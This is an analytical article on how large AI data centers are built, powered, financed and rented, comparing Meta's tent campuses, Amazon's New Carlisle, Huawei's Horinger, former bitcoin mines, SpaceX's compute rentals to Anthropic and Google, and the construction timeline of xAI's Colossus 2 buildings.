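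Leaving out backup generators saves money and avoids the wait for equipment with long delivery times, but a power failure then stops the computers. This is more acceptable for training than for answering users, because a training run can resume from its last saved state.

The shells went up quickly. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* dates the land clearing for the northern group of tents to June 1, 2025. One tent had a roof by October 14, four and a half months later, and the first five all had roofs by mid-January. By comparison, QTS's building in Iowa took about eleven months.

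But the tents could not run until they had electricity. Meta planned to power each group of six with its own gas plant. On August 31, 2026, infrared drone video showed warm roof vents on four tents in the southern group and none on the other two. The plant beside them was running at about 69% of its turbine capacity, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. In the north, twelve tents looked finished but did not yet have their power plants. Epoch AI estimates that the first six northern tents started at the end of November. That estimate relies on planning documents with dates ranging from the third quarter to late 2026, so the campus's current 676 MW is less certain than the 471 MW it had in August.

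If that estimate is right, the northern tents took about 18 months from land clearing to operation, two months longer than Amazon's permanent buildings at New Carlisle. The last six tents looked complete in August 2026, but they will probably take much longer to start operating because their power plant is not due until the third quarter of 2028.

A tent costs far less than the chips inside it. Epoch AI's figures imply that each tent holds about 12,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which would cost about $700 million at Cleanview's figure of $60,000 each. Meta therefore has good reason to put up the tents early and delay the chips until the power is nearly ready. A finished tent is poor evidence of working compute. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had about 760,000 H100-equivalents as of late May, which would have made it the largest site in the world. It has since lowered its estimate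 for that month to 419,000, well below New Carlisle's.

### Why hyperscalers accept a slower start

A large site can keep growing after its first building opens. Colossus 1 will probably stop at 340 MW, but New Carlisle started with 398 MW and added another 639 MW in the next 16 months. Abilene added 721 MW in 13 months. At those rates, New Carlisle added the equivalent of Colossus 1 every eight or nine months, and Abilene about every six. Crews were already preparing the later buildings when the first ones opened, so each addition did not require another 16-month wait like the one before first operation.

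Meta has even more room to expand, having bought about 1,400 acres next to Hyperion's original 2,250 (Goldman, 2026, *Meta’s Hyperion AI data center will sprawl to four times the size*). Louisiana's economic development agency says that Meta will expand the campus to 5 GW of IT capacity, at a cost of more than $50 billion (Opportunity Louisiana, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*). That capacity is well over twice the power that Epoch AI forecasts for 2029. Epoch AI includes only planned capacity that it considers likely to be finished, so the 5 GW figure is better read as an ambition.

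Building from the ground up also lets a company arrange the whole site around the chips. At Fairwater Wisconsin, the GPUs, storage and cooling plant are in separate buildings, according to Lockwood. The GPU building holds NVIDIA racks rated at 140 kW each, in rows of 1,360 kW. Storage and the ordinary processors that prepare training data are next door, where air cooling is enough. Lockwood infers that the network has several parallel layers, so that the pieces of one message can take different routes and one busy link does not delay the rest.

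Microsoft used 46.6 miles of foundation piles and 72.6 miles of mechanical piping to build its Fairwater data center, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Unlike a company converting a warehouse, Microsoft could plan space for the piping from the start. It is repeating the design at other sites, and Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* describes Fairwater as a blueprint for linking such sites into one distributed supercomputer.

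Special cooling cannot be the reason in every case, because New Carlisle has no external cooling plant and cools its chips directly with air, as Amazon does in many of its data centers. This simple design may have helped Amazon open seven buildings together, but Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Epoch AI also assumes that Amazon will put the newer Trainium3 chips in the 14 buildings still to come.

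Long-term power is a stronger reason for the largest sites. For Hyperion, Entergy plans three gas plants totaling 2.3 GW, costing $3.2 billion, and seven more totaling 5.2 GW, according to Lockwood's *AI datacenters*. Together they would be enough for 5 GW of computers and their cooling. A utility is unlikely to build on that scale for a customer that might leave in a few years, and a company is unlikely to buy thousands of acres unless it expects to get the power. This arrangement suits a campus that will house several generations of chips, but it is much less useful to a developer that needs 100,000 chips by the end of the summer.

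Hyperscalers can also wait longer for a new campus because they have other sites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon opened a campus in Madison County, Mississippi, in the same month as the one in New Carlisle, adding another 210,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic. xAI had no comparable sites in 2024.

Opening later is less of a disadvantage than the dates suggest, because a company does not have to buy chips until the end of construction. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's Hyperion will have about 2,500 H100-equivalents per megawatt, more than three times as many as Amazon's New Carlisle has now. Amazon could close much of that gap by replacing its chips, but it would have to buy a second set. Amazon can already use New Carlisle, though, while Meta has to train its models elsewhere until Hyperion opens.

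### Huawei's campus at Horinger

China's large AI data centers are much smaller. One of the best documented is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when the paper was published in November 2026, and is about 5.5% using Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2. Horinger may not be the largest in China, since Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 H100-equivalents for a campus that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be using.

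Cottier and Bye left out one of the three zones at Horinger because its buildings have too few cooling towers for AI chips. In the other two zones, they looked for signs that the equipment was running, such as water vapor above the towers and colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is taking the picture. They then inferred the chips from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and use. The wide interval is reasonable because the method has so many steps.

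Construction speed explains little of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates land clearing to October 2023 and first operation to June 2025, 20 months later, which is faster than either Fairwater site. But the first building had only 42 MW, and the whole campus has reached 170 MW. That is about 14% of Colossus 2's power, but Horinger has only 5.5% of its compute. The chips account for the rest of the gap. Relative to an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work, while NVIDIA's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times the work. Abilene has about 2.6 times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger.

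## Rented capacity and sites that already had power

Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, have mostly rented their capacity, from the hyperscalers and increasingly from smaller companies. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW of compute by October 2026, but only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of that was at specific sites. Suppliers had promised the rest, but its location was not known.

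### Who pays and who carries the risk

Rental arrangements differ mainly in who buys the chips and how long the customer has to keep paying.

| Arrangement | What the supplier pays for | What the customer pays for | Usual commitment for large AI sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Land, building, power and cooling equipment | Rent, electricity and its own chips | 10 to 15 years |
| GPU cloud | Chips and network, plus a building or the rent on one | A fee for working chips | 2 to 5 years |
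| SpaceX's 2026 agreements | Everything | A monthly fee | About 3 years, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

Landlords want long leases because they borrow much of the construction cost, and lenders want enough rent to cover the debt. Chips lose value much faster than buildings do, so companies that rent out chips accept shorter contracts. These are often "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer owes the fee whether or not it uses the chips.

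Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave sign leases that last much longer than their customers' contracts. CoreWeave rents buildings for 12 or 15 years, buys chips largely with borrowed money, and sells the use of them under contracts that averaged about four years when it went public in 2025. If its customers leave when their contracts end, CoreWeave still owes years of rent and owns a large stock of aging chips. The AI developer puts up the least capital and can leave the soonest, but it pays a margin to every company in the chain and can do little to speed up a late building.

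### Former bitcoin mines

AI developers want a bitcoin mine for its substation and its right to draw hundreds of megawatts, which a new applicant might wait about four years to get. They have little use for the building. Mining machines can run in a cheap shed cooled by outside air, without backup generators, because a miner loses only a little income when the power fails.

Lake Mariner, on the shore of Lake Ontario in New York, was the site of a coal-fired power plant until 2020. TeraWulf then used the plant's grid connection to mine bitcoin, and later put up new buildings for AI beside its mining halls. Epoch AI lists the GPU cloud company Fluidstack as the owner of the site's computing capacity, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as the users. Fluidstack was a young company without the credit to support ten-year leases on this scale, so in 2025 Google guaranteed about $3.2 billion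 of its obligations and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Google therefore carries part of the financial risk of a site that its competitor Anthropic uses.

CoreWeave rents two former cryptocurrency mines in Texas. The British miner Argo Blockchain opened Helios, in west Texas, in 2022 and sold it that December to the financial company Galaxy Digital for $65 million. The miner Core Scientific leases the other site, in Denton, north of Dallas, to CoreWeave. Epoch AI names Microsoft as the user of Helios but gives no user for Denton.

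| Site | Observed H100-equivalents | Forecast as of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denton | 7,800 in May 2025; 130,000 in February 2026 | 250,000 by the end of June 2026 |
| Lake Mariner | 20,000 in October 2025; 110,000 in May 2026 | 470,000 by the end of March 2027 |
| Helios | none in April 2026 | 160,000 by the end of June 2026; 480,000 by January 2028 |

These are useful amounts of compute, but in May 2026 each site was still much smaller than Abilene, which had about 510,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate.

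Existing power did not make Helios much faster to build than other large sites. CoreWeave signed its first lease there in March 2025, and Epoch AI expected the first capacity 15 months later. New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months from land clearing to first operation. A Bitcoin mine needs new cooling, backup power and network connections, and usually new or heavily rebuilt data halls, so most of the construction time remains. Existing power saves time before construction, because the developer does not have to wait years in the utility's queue.

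### Former industrial sites

Old industrial land can offer the same advantage, though the two best-known examples have been slow. General Motors made cars in Lordstown, Ohio, until 2019. An electric-truck startup and then the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn owned the plant before the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in 2025. SoftBank planned to make data-center equipment in the factory. It also broke ground in Lordstown on a new data center for OpenAI, whereas xAI converted an existing building in Memphis. Epoch AI's June 2026 list showed no working capacity at Lordstown and gave no opening date.

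Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin stands on land that Foxconn chose in 2017 for a $10 billion display factory. Local governments cleared homes and built roads and water mains, and the regional transmission company added a substation. Foxconn built only a small part of what it had promised. Microsoft began buying the land in 2023 and put up all the data-center buildings itself. Even with this infrastructure in place, the first phase took about twice as long to open as Amazon's campus on Indiana farmland.

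### How SpaceX became a landlord

A developer that needs compute within a few months cannot wait for a mine or a factory site to be rebuilt, so it has to find a company with working chips to spare. SpaceX had spare chips in the spring of 2026 because it was moving its own training from Colossus 1 to its second Memphis site, Colossus 2. The prospectus for its stock-market listing called renting out compute a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The design company ZURB says the capacity was rented out because xAI had trouble running Colossus 1 well, but it cites no evidence for this.

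Anthropic signed first, in May, for all of Colossus 1 and some of the newer GB200 chips at Colossus 2. It planned to use them mainly to answer requests from Claude subscribers. Google signed on June 5.

| | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | More than 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus 2 | About 110,000 GPUs |
| Full monthly fee | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Reduced fee during the ramp | May and June 2026 | Until the end of September 2026 |
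| End date | May 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if it runs to the end | Nearly $45 billion | About $30 billion |
| Early exit | 90 days' notice by either side | The same, but only after December 31, 2026 |

The terms come from SpaceX's filings. Willison (2026) quotes them on the Anthropic deal, and Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes them on the Google deal. According to Particle News (2026), if SpaceX had not supplied all the chips by September 30 or within a one-month grace period after that, Google could cancel, or keep the chips it had and pay proportionally less.

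Together the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue (Fortune, 2026), but the firm commitments are much smaller. Anthropic is only ever bound for the next 90 days, or about $3.75 billion. If Google gives notice on January 1, 2027, it will pay the full fee for six months in total, or $5.5 billion, plus the reduced fees before October. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (2026) makes a similar point about the Google contract and adds that SpaceX must spend cash to earn the fees before it receives them. According to Fortune's August report, SpaceX reported $14.1 billion in new cloud agreements for the second quarter, less than a fifth of the $75 billion that the two contracts would pay in full. The lower figure presumably leaves out most of what the customers could still cancel.

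SpaceX pays for the capacity and bears most of the risk that demand will fall. In the second quarter it spent about $15.8 billion on AI infrastructure, while the new agreements added $1.6 billion of revenue, according to the transcript of its August earnings call (SpaceX, 2026). Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said new spending on compute pays for itself in less than a year, but a customer that gives 90 days' notice could be gone well before then. The risk is lower at Colossus 1, which SpaceX had already built. Anthropic's annual fee is $15 billion, more than the site's estimated total cost of $12.9 billion, although the fee also covers part of Colossus 2.

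The notice period is a risk for the customers too. SpaceX develops Grok in competition with both of them, and with three months' warning it could demand a higher price, or take back the chips if it came to value the compute more than the rent. Losing the chips would be more serious for Anthropic than for Google, which has many other data centers. Anthropic would lose the equivalent of a large campus, and three months is far too short to build a replacement.

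*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk warned his engineers that renting out the chips might be more profitable than using them to develop AI. It also says that renting provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue, which is probably too high. SpaceX's AI division brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, or 52%, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026), but that division also includes Grok and the social network X.

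SpaceX has also found other customers. In the first weeks of July it signed another $6.7 billion of business, covering only six months from October, without naming the buyers. ZURB lists two more tenants, Reflection AI, an AI developer, and Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX has since acquired. In late November Musk said that Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If so, Google is less likely to leave early, though the claim comes from the seller.

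### The price of speed

Renting a gigawatt of GPUs costs about $12 billion a year, assuming an ordinary rate of $3 per GPU-hour, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026) in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, written for SemiAnalysis. They estimate that OpenAI pays Microsoft a similar rate, about $14 billion per gigawatt. They put the price at $30 to 50 billion for a large block of capacity ready within three to five months.

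Musk had given the same range on the earnings call three days earlier, as a guess at what each watt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could earn, so the two figures may not be independent. The Google contract provides a separate check. Its monthly fee of $920 million for 110,000 GPUs works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, nearly four times the ordinary rate. If those chips use as much power as the ones in the $12 billion estimate, renting a gigawatt of them would cost about $46 billion a year. The delivery time fits too, since SpaceX had less than four months from signing to supply all the GPUs.

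Anthropic got a lower price. Its fee comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour if spread over Colossus 1 alone, and the real figure must be lower because Anthropic also gets chips at Colossus 2. But most of the GPUs in Colossus 1 are H100s and H200s, older chips that would normally rent for less.

Some claims about how quickly SpaceX recovers its spending seem too optimistic. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggests that the company could do so in under a month, based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. That figure almost certainly leaves out the chips. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use a full cost of $50 billion per gigawatt, nearly 20 times as much. They say that SpaceX recovers its money in less than a year, but at their own cost estimate and an annual rent of $30 to 50 billion per gigawatt, it would take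 12 to 20 months, before counting electricity and staff.

### Are sites scarcer than chips?

TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor research firm, argues that the AI industry's real bottleneck is "compute and power infrastructure", not GPUs, as the industry had thought. The premium SpaceX charges seems to support this. A customer that can wait pays about a quarter as much per GPU, so most of SpaceX's price appears to be for a powered building that is ready now. Nadella's complaint that Microsoft had chips but no powered buildings ready for them is also consistent with this.

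SpaceX rents out the chips and the site as one product, so a shortage of either would raise the price. Its plans suggest that it expects chips to be harder to get than sites in 2027. On the August call, Musk said that SpaceX aimed to have "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment than we have GPUs". He expected about 15 GW of power by the end of 2027, but compute closer to 10 GW than to 5. He said it made sense to have power waiting for the chips because GPUs cost much more than the rest of a data center. He also said that memory chips were the industry's limiting factor, because their output grows by about 20% a year while demand grows by 200% or more. Musk was talking to investors who wanted to hear that prices would stay high, but SpaceX would be unlikely to plan for a surplus of sites if it found them harder to get than chips.

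The value of the compute to the tenant could explain much of the premium. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn more than $100 billion a year by selling access to models running on a gigawatt of GB300 chips. At that rate, a month's delay would cost over $8 billion in lost sales, and even $46 billion a year in rent would leave a large profit. The estimate comes from a simulation and assumes enough customers to keep the chips busy at current prices. It is still plausible that the compute is worth a high rent, because both known tenants rented to serve existing customers. Google called its contract a short-term bridge to meet unexpectedly strong demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI agent platform for businesses.

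Customers are also paying for the option to leave early. A four-year contract at the ordinary rate commits a company to $48 billion per gigawatt. A company that needs the capacity for less than a year would pay less in total at $46 billion a year, and it would not be left with unwanted chips in the third and fourth years. Under the longer contract, it could sublet those chips, but only at the market rate at the time.

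Few sellers can offer 100,000 GPUs in a single block at short notice. A seller with so little competition can set its price by what the customer stands to earn instead of by its own costs, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say Musk prices his clusters this way. The premium is good evidence that finished capacity was scarce in 2026, but it reveals little about which part was in short supply. Rents for powered buildings without chips would reveal more. If sites were the main shortage, those rents should have risen about as steeply as the price of SpaceX's GPUs.

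### Microsoft's 10 GW

Buyers can still find a lot of capacity if they accept a later delivery date. Microsoft sharply reduced its leasing in late 2024, but by August 2026 it had signed binding contracts for more than 10 GW that year, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Most of this capacity will arrive in late 2027 and 2028. Ontiveros and colleagues value the contracts at about $300 billion, or $30 billion per gigawatt over their full terms. SpaceX's customers pay at least that much per gigawatt for a single year, if the estimated range is right. The comparison is rough because the contracts cover different things, from complete GPU clouds to electricity alone.

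The 10 GW figure combines leases, GPU-cloud contracts, construction starts on Microsoft's own buildings, and large power agreements. Some of the capacity is therefore not rented, and a site could appear twice if Microsoft started a building there and bought its power separately.

Microsoft needs the capacity partly because it also rents computing to others. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from it, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate is about 7 GW. This leaves Microsoft short of chips for its own products, including those that run on OpenAI's models and earn far more per gigawatt than OpenAI pays in rent. They predict that Microsoft will fill the gap by renting 3 GW from SpaceX at $50 billion per gigawatt per year. No such deal was in place when they wrote, and SpaceX did not have 3 GW to rent. It had 1.4 GW at the end of June and expected a little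 over 2 GW by the end of the year, much of it already promised to Anthropic and Google.

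## xAI's second Memphis site, from bought warehouses to new buildings

SpaceX could rent out all of Colossus 1 because it had a larger site, Colossus 2, eight miles away. Colossus 2 started in 2025 as another converted warehouse. By late October 2026 it had three buildings in operation and 1,246 MW of IT power, more than any other AI data center. *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (Winer, 2026) puts the total for all known AI sites expected in the European Union by the end of 2026 at 1,074 MW.

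SpaceX converted two of the three buildings and built the third from scratch. It is now working on two more, one conversion and one new building. All five are within about a mile and a quarter of the first, and one company is responsible for all of them, so they allow a closer comparison of conversion and new construction than campuses in different states do.

### The first warehouse and its 91 days

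On March 7, 2025, xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse on Tulane Road in south Memphis, along with two neighboring plots. The purchase covered 100 acres and cost $80 million, according to Baxtel's *xAI*. That is less than 1% of the $9.1 billion that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates for the first group of chips and their facility, so the building was a minor expense, as it was at Colossus 1. Crews were already clearing land beside the warehouse on February 28, a week before the purchase.

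By August 22, satellite images showed 119 air-cooled chillers, according to a count by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Together the chillers could remove about 200 MW of heat, enough to cool 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips. Musk had shown racks in the building in July. The images showed no turbines or substation beside the warehouse, because xAI was running power lines from a former Duke Energy power plant it had bought just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The site still had no utility supply in spring 2026, according to Cleanview.

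Epoch AI believes the first cluster was running by October 19, 2025. SpaceX's prospectus lists about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 MW of "compute power" for the cluster. The 210 MW covers only GPU servers and corresponds to the 239 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's estimate.

In the same prospectus, SpaceX says it brought this cluster online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The turbines in Southaven were not fully connected on September 8, so the cluster probably came online between that date and October 19. The 91 days would then have begun between June 9 and July 20, three to four and a half months after xAI bought the building. They cannot have begun with the purchase, because they would have ended on June 6, before the racks arrived.

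The conversion therefore took between 185 and 226 days from purchase to first operation. Colossus 1 took at least 155 days from the lease to its first 100,000 chips. The second project was probably a little slower, but its first cluster was much larger, with 239 MW of IT power compared with 139 MW. Seven months is still fast, and it is a fairer figure than 91 days to compare with a two-year benchmark, which presumably includes constructing the building.

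The site then grew more slowly than Musk suggested. In January 2026 he announced a gigawatt-scale cluster, based on 550,000 chips, but Epoch AI saw only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. On September 25, more than eight months later, Musk counted 550,000 chips at the site, 卜 reports in *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍*, so the January figure evidently described what the site would eventually hold.

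The cause of the next stage's delay is unclear, but the cooling was unfinished that winter. xAI had cooled the first cluster with chillers, which arrive as complete units. For the next one it added large arrays of fans called dry coolers, which take longer to assemble. The first array looked almost complete on January 13 and was running by April 6. By then Epoch AI counted a second cluster, with 110,000 of the newer GB300 chips, and 490 MW of IT power in total.

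### MACROHARDRR, the second warehouse

In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues considered how xAI could fit more than a gigawatt at the site. The warehouse was 40 feet high, so xAI could have doubled the usable space by adding a second floor. It could also have used an unusual layout, built a smaller building on one of the spare plots, or bought more property, perhaps in Mississippi.

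xAI bought another warehouse. On December 30, 2025, Musk wrote that the company had acquired "a third building called MACROHARDRR", a name that may be a play on Microsoft, according to the Cyprus Mail. Musk did not give its location, but The Information traced it through property records to Southaven, where it adjoins Colossus 2, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025). The first two buildings in Musk's count were the Electrolux factory and the Tulane Road warehouse. Measured AI gives the three conversions a combined floor area of 2.6 million square feet, which leaves roughly 800,000 for MACROHARDRR.

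xAI planned to start the conversion in 2026. On April 6, crews were just beginning to build an array of dry coolers beside the warehouse. Only ten weeks later, on June 15, Epoch AI estimated that the whole site had another 220,000 GB300 chips and a total of 946 MW of IT power. Its estimates of cooling (about 850 MW) and of available power (about 900 MW) were close to that total.

Most of the new chips were probably in MACROHARDRR, since the Tulane Road warehouse already held the first two clusters. This is an inference, because Epoch AI does not divide the June total between the two buildings, and SpaceX was also enlarging the cooling plant at Tulane Road. If it is right, MACROHARDRR was operating about five and a half months after Musk announced its purchase.

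These two conversions brought Colossus 2 to its first gigawatt. Epoch AI puts the site's total power at 1.35 times its IT power. At that ratio, total power rose from about 660 MW on April 6 to 1,280 MW on June 15. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between 13 and 15.5 months after the first land clearing, close to xAI's own projection and in about half the time New Carlisle and Abilene took.

### Why neighboring buildings are worth more to a trainer

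xAI could probably have found empty warehouses elsewhere in the country more easily than next door. A company that trains large models has a strong reason to prefer the neighboring one, because the chips working on a model have to exchange data continually.

Usually, different groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different examples. At the end of each step, the groups combine their corrections to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. No group can properly begin the next step until this is done, so slow links between groups leave expensive chips idle.

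If a model has two trillion parameters and two buildings send each other a 16-bit correction for every parameter, 32 trillion bits must travel in each direction. A single 800-gigabit-per-second link would take 40 seconds to carry them, while a thousand of them would take 0.04 seconds. If a training step lasts ten seconds, the single link would leave the chips idle most of the time. Engineers can reduce the traffic by compressing the corrections or exchanging them less often, but they then have to make sure the model still learns as well.

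The company can afford a thousand links between neighboring buildings because it can lay its own fiber and use relatively cheap optical modules, the devices that turn electrical signals into light. Common modules work over cables up to 500 meters or 2 kilometers long, depending on the type. Baxtel puts the new building MiniHard 0.24 miles from the Tulane Road warehouse, MACROHARDRR 0.38 miles, and the two unfinished sites, Spam and Gun Range, 0.65 and 1.23 miles. All four are within 2 kilometers in a straight line, though the cable to Gun Range may have to be longer than that.

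Colossus 1 is 8.1 miles (13 kilometers) away. Light crosses that much fiber in about 65 microseconds, so the delay would hardly affect a training step that lasts seconds. Connecting the sites is expensive because it requires laying enough fiber across other people's land and installing stronger optical equipment at each end. Measured AI nevertheless describes the three converted buildings, including Colossus 1, as behaving like one machine. Since Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, SpaceX cannot currently use it that way for its own models.

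The owner of neighboring buildings can use them together for one very large training run and later divide them among smaller jobs or tenants, while scattered buildings are well suited only to the smaller jobs. Epoch AI says that more computing capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models. Neighboring buildings can also share a power plant, batteries, spare parts and construction crews.

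The advantage is smaller for a company that has learned to train across distant sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call Google the master of this, and Microsoft designed its Fairwater campuses to be linked. The advantage nearly disappears when a company uses the chips for inference (running finished models to answer users' requests), because a small group of chips can handle each request without exchanging data with the rest of the site.

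Epoch AI gets 1,246 MW for Colossus 2 by adding up the buildings, whether or not a network connects them. Tenants also use part of the site, so that capacity may not all belong to one training cluster.

### MiniHard, Gun Range and Spam

SpaceX began putting up the frame of MiniHard in March 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call it Musk's "first true greenfield" data center and expected it to reach 450 to 500 MW in about five months. It is much smaller than the two warehouses but is designed for 220,000 GB300 chips (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска*). The Tulane Road warehouse had the same number of chips in April, spread over a million square feet. A company that designs its own building can evidently pack chips much more tightly, which also shortens the cables between them.

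Five months from March would have been August. The roof was half complete on June 15, and on September 25 Musk said that 220,000 more GB300s would start running the following week. In a September report, Jin linked those chips to MiniHard. Jin also assigned the other 440,000 that Musk expected by the end of the year to the building, which would give it three times as many chips as it was designed for. Epoch AI counted the building as operational based on an image from October 28.

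MiniHard therefore took between six and eight months from the first vertical work to first operation. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) gives about five months, but that figure covers only the time to the end of construction. Epoch AI erred in the opposite direction, as in August it did not expect the building to be complete until February 2027.

MiniHard was probably not full when it opened. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site rose by 300 MW between June and October, well below the 450 to 500 MW planned for this building alone. Epoch AI's October figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents corresponds to about 584,000 GB200 and GB300 chips. Musk's count would have been 770,000 if the September batch had started on time. This 1.3-fold difference is within the usual error of Epoch AI's power estimates, so it might also be a measurement error.

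The next new building, Gun Range, is in Southaven, on 51 acres where the city's police and firefighters used to train. Strebig (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* that on September 1 the city approved the design of a "data storage" building of about 660,000 square feet, directly across from SpaceX's power plant. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect construction to take about four months.

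Spam is a former food warehouse that SpaceX is converting for inference, so it can use a simpler network than a building meant for training. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced both sites around the beginning of November. The two are supposed to hold about 420,000 GB300 chips in total and be operating by the end of the year. At Colossus 2's average of 2.1 kW of IT power per chip, they would need about 900 MW.

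| Building | Start | First operation | IT power | Chips | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulane Road warehouse (converted) | Bought March 7, 2025 | September or October 2025 | 239 MW at first, about 490 MW by April 2026 | 110,000 GB200 and 110,000 GB300 | Training |
| MACROHARDRR (converted) | Purchase announced December 30, 2025 | Probably by June 15, 2026 | Up to about 456 MW in June 2026 | Up to about 220,000 GB300 in June 2026 | Training |
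| MiniHard (new) | Vertical work from March 2026 | Between late September and October 28, 2026 | 450 to 500 MW planned | 220,000 GB300 planned | Unclear |
| Gun Range (new) | Design approved September 1, 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 | About 900 MW together with Spam | 420,000 GB300 together with Spam | Unclear |
| Spam (converted) | Announced around November 1, 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 | See Gun Range | See Gun Range | Inference |

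The power figures for MACROHARDRR, Gun Range and Spam are calculated from the site's totals. The two older buildings were originally intended for training, and SpaceX now rents out part of the site.

### How much time the conversions saved

The two finished conversions took five and a half to seven and a half months from purchase to first operation. MiniHard, a new building, took six to eight months from the start of vertical construction. The ranges are similar, but MiniHard's excludes grading and foundations. If that work took one or two months, MiniHard took seven to ten months in total.

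MiniHard also allows a more direct estimate of how much time an existing shell saves this company. SpaceX started the frame in March and had half a roof in mid-June, so the frame, walls and roof probably took about four months. An old warehouse makes that work and the foundations unnecessary. The saving should be smaller than the combined time for both, because electricians can begin in one part of a building while crews are still closing another. A saving of two to four months seems plausible, which is enough to matter to a developer short of compute but far less than the difference between 122 days and two years.

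One new building is too little evidence to make the figure more precise. A first building on empty land would have taken longer, because MiniHard's crews had already finished two conversions on the same site and could connect it to a power plant and a network that were largely in place. On the other hand, SpaceX may have had MiniHard ready in August and then waited a month or more for chips or power, in which case construction did not determine the opening date.

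The second conversion was probably one to two months quicker than the first, even though it added more power. That difference is nearly as large as the estimated time saved by starting with an existing building. Experience, chip deliveries and the state of the power plant could each explain why the second was quicker.

SpaceX's choices suggest that the saving is not decisive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote in August that another retrofit was still an option for the company, and SpaceX then started both a retrofit and a new building for the same deadline. Suitable warehouses beside its power plant are scarce. A company that wants its chips close together may prefer a new building in the right place to an old one several miles away, even if the new one takes a few months longer.

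xAI also fitted out MiniHard quickly. The building began operating at most 135 days after its roof was half finished, while the slower buildings at New Carlisle and Abilene took longer than that after their roofs were complete. xAI's speed therefore did not depend on starting with an existing building.

### Whether Gun Range opened on time

As of December 6, 2026, there was no sign that Gun Range had opened, but its deadline had not passed. Epoch AI's latest count, based on the October 28 image, includes only the three older buildings.

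The schedule is very tight. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, no data hall at the new sites had risen above ground by September 14. To open on December 31, Gun Range would have to go from first frame to working computers in at most 108 days, a process that took at least 180 days at MiniHard. At MiniHard's pace, Gun Range would open between mid-March and mid-May 2027.

Musk's targets have also moved. In September he expected 220,000 GB300s in November and, if all went well, another 220,000 by late December. The total of 440,000 is close to the 420,000 he later announced for Gun Range and Spam, so he was probably describing the same two sites. If so, the November batch had slipped to the end of the year by the time he named the sites.

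On December 6 Musk wrote that Colossus 2 would be about double Epoch AI's 1,246 MW "within ~30 days", or by early January. He did not list the buildings involved. Double that figure is 2,492 MW, or about 1.17 million chips at the site's average power per chip. His September plan ended at 1.21 million chips, so the new target requires nearly all of that plan, including almost all of Gun Range and Spam. Some of the growth may already have happened, because Epoch AI's figure was more than five weeks old when he wrote.

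Epoch AI projects only 1,776 MW in the first quarter of 2027. That would be an increase of 530 MW, about 40% of what Musk promised, and part of it would come from filling the rest of MiniHard. The power supply is also uncertain. Musk says a new grid connection will add almost 1 GW, but the utility has not confirmed a figure or date, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

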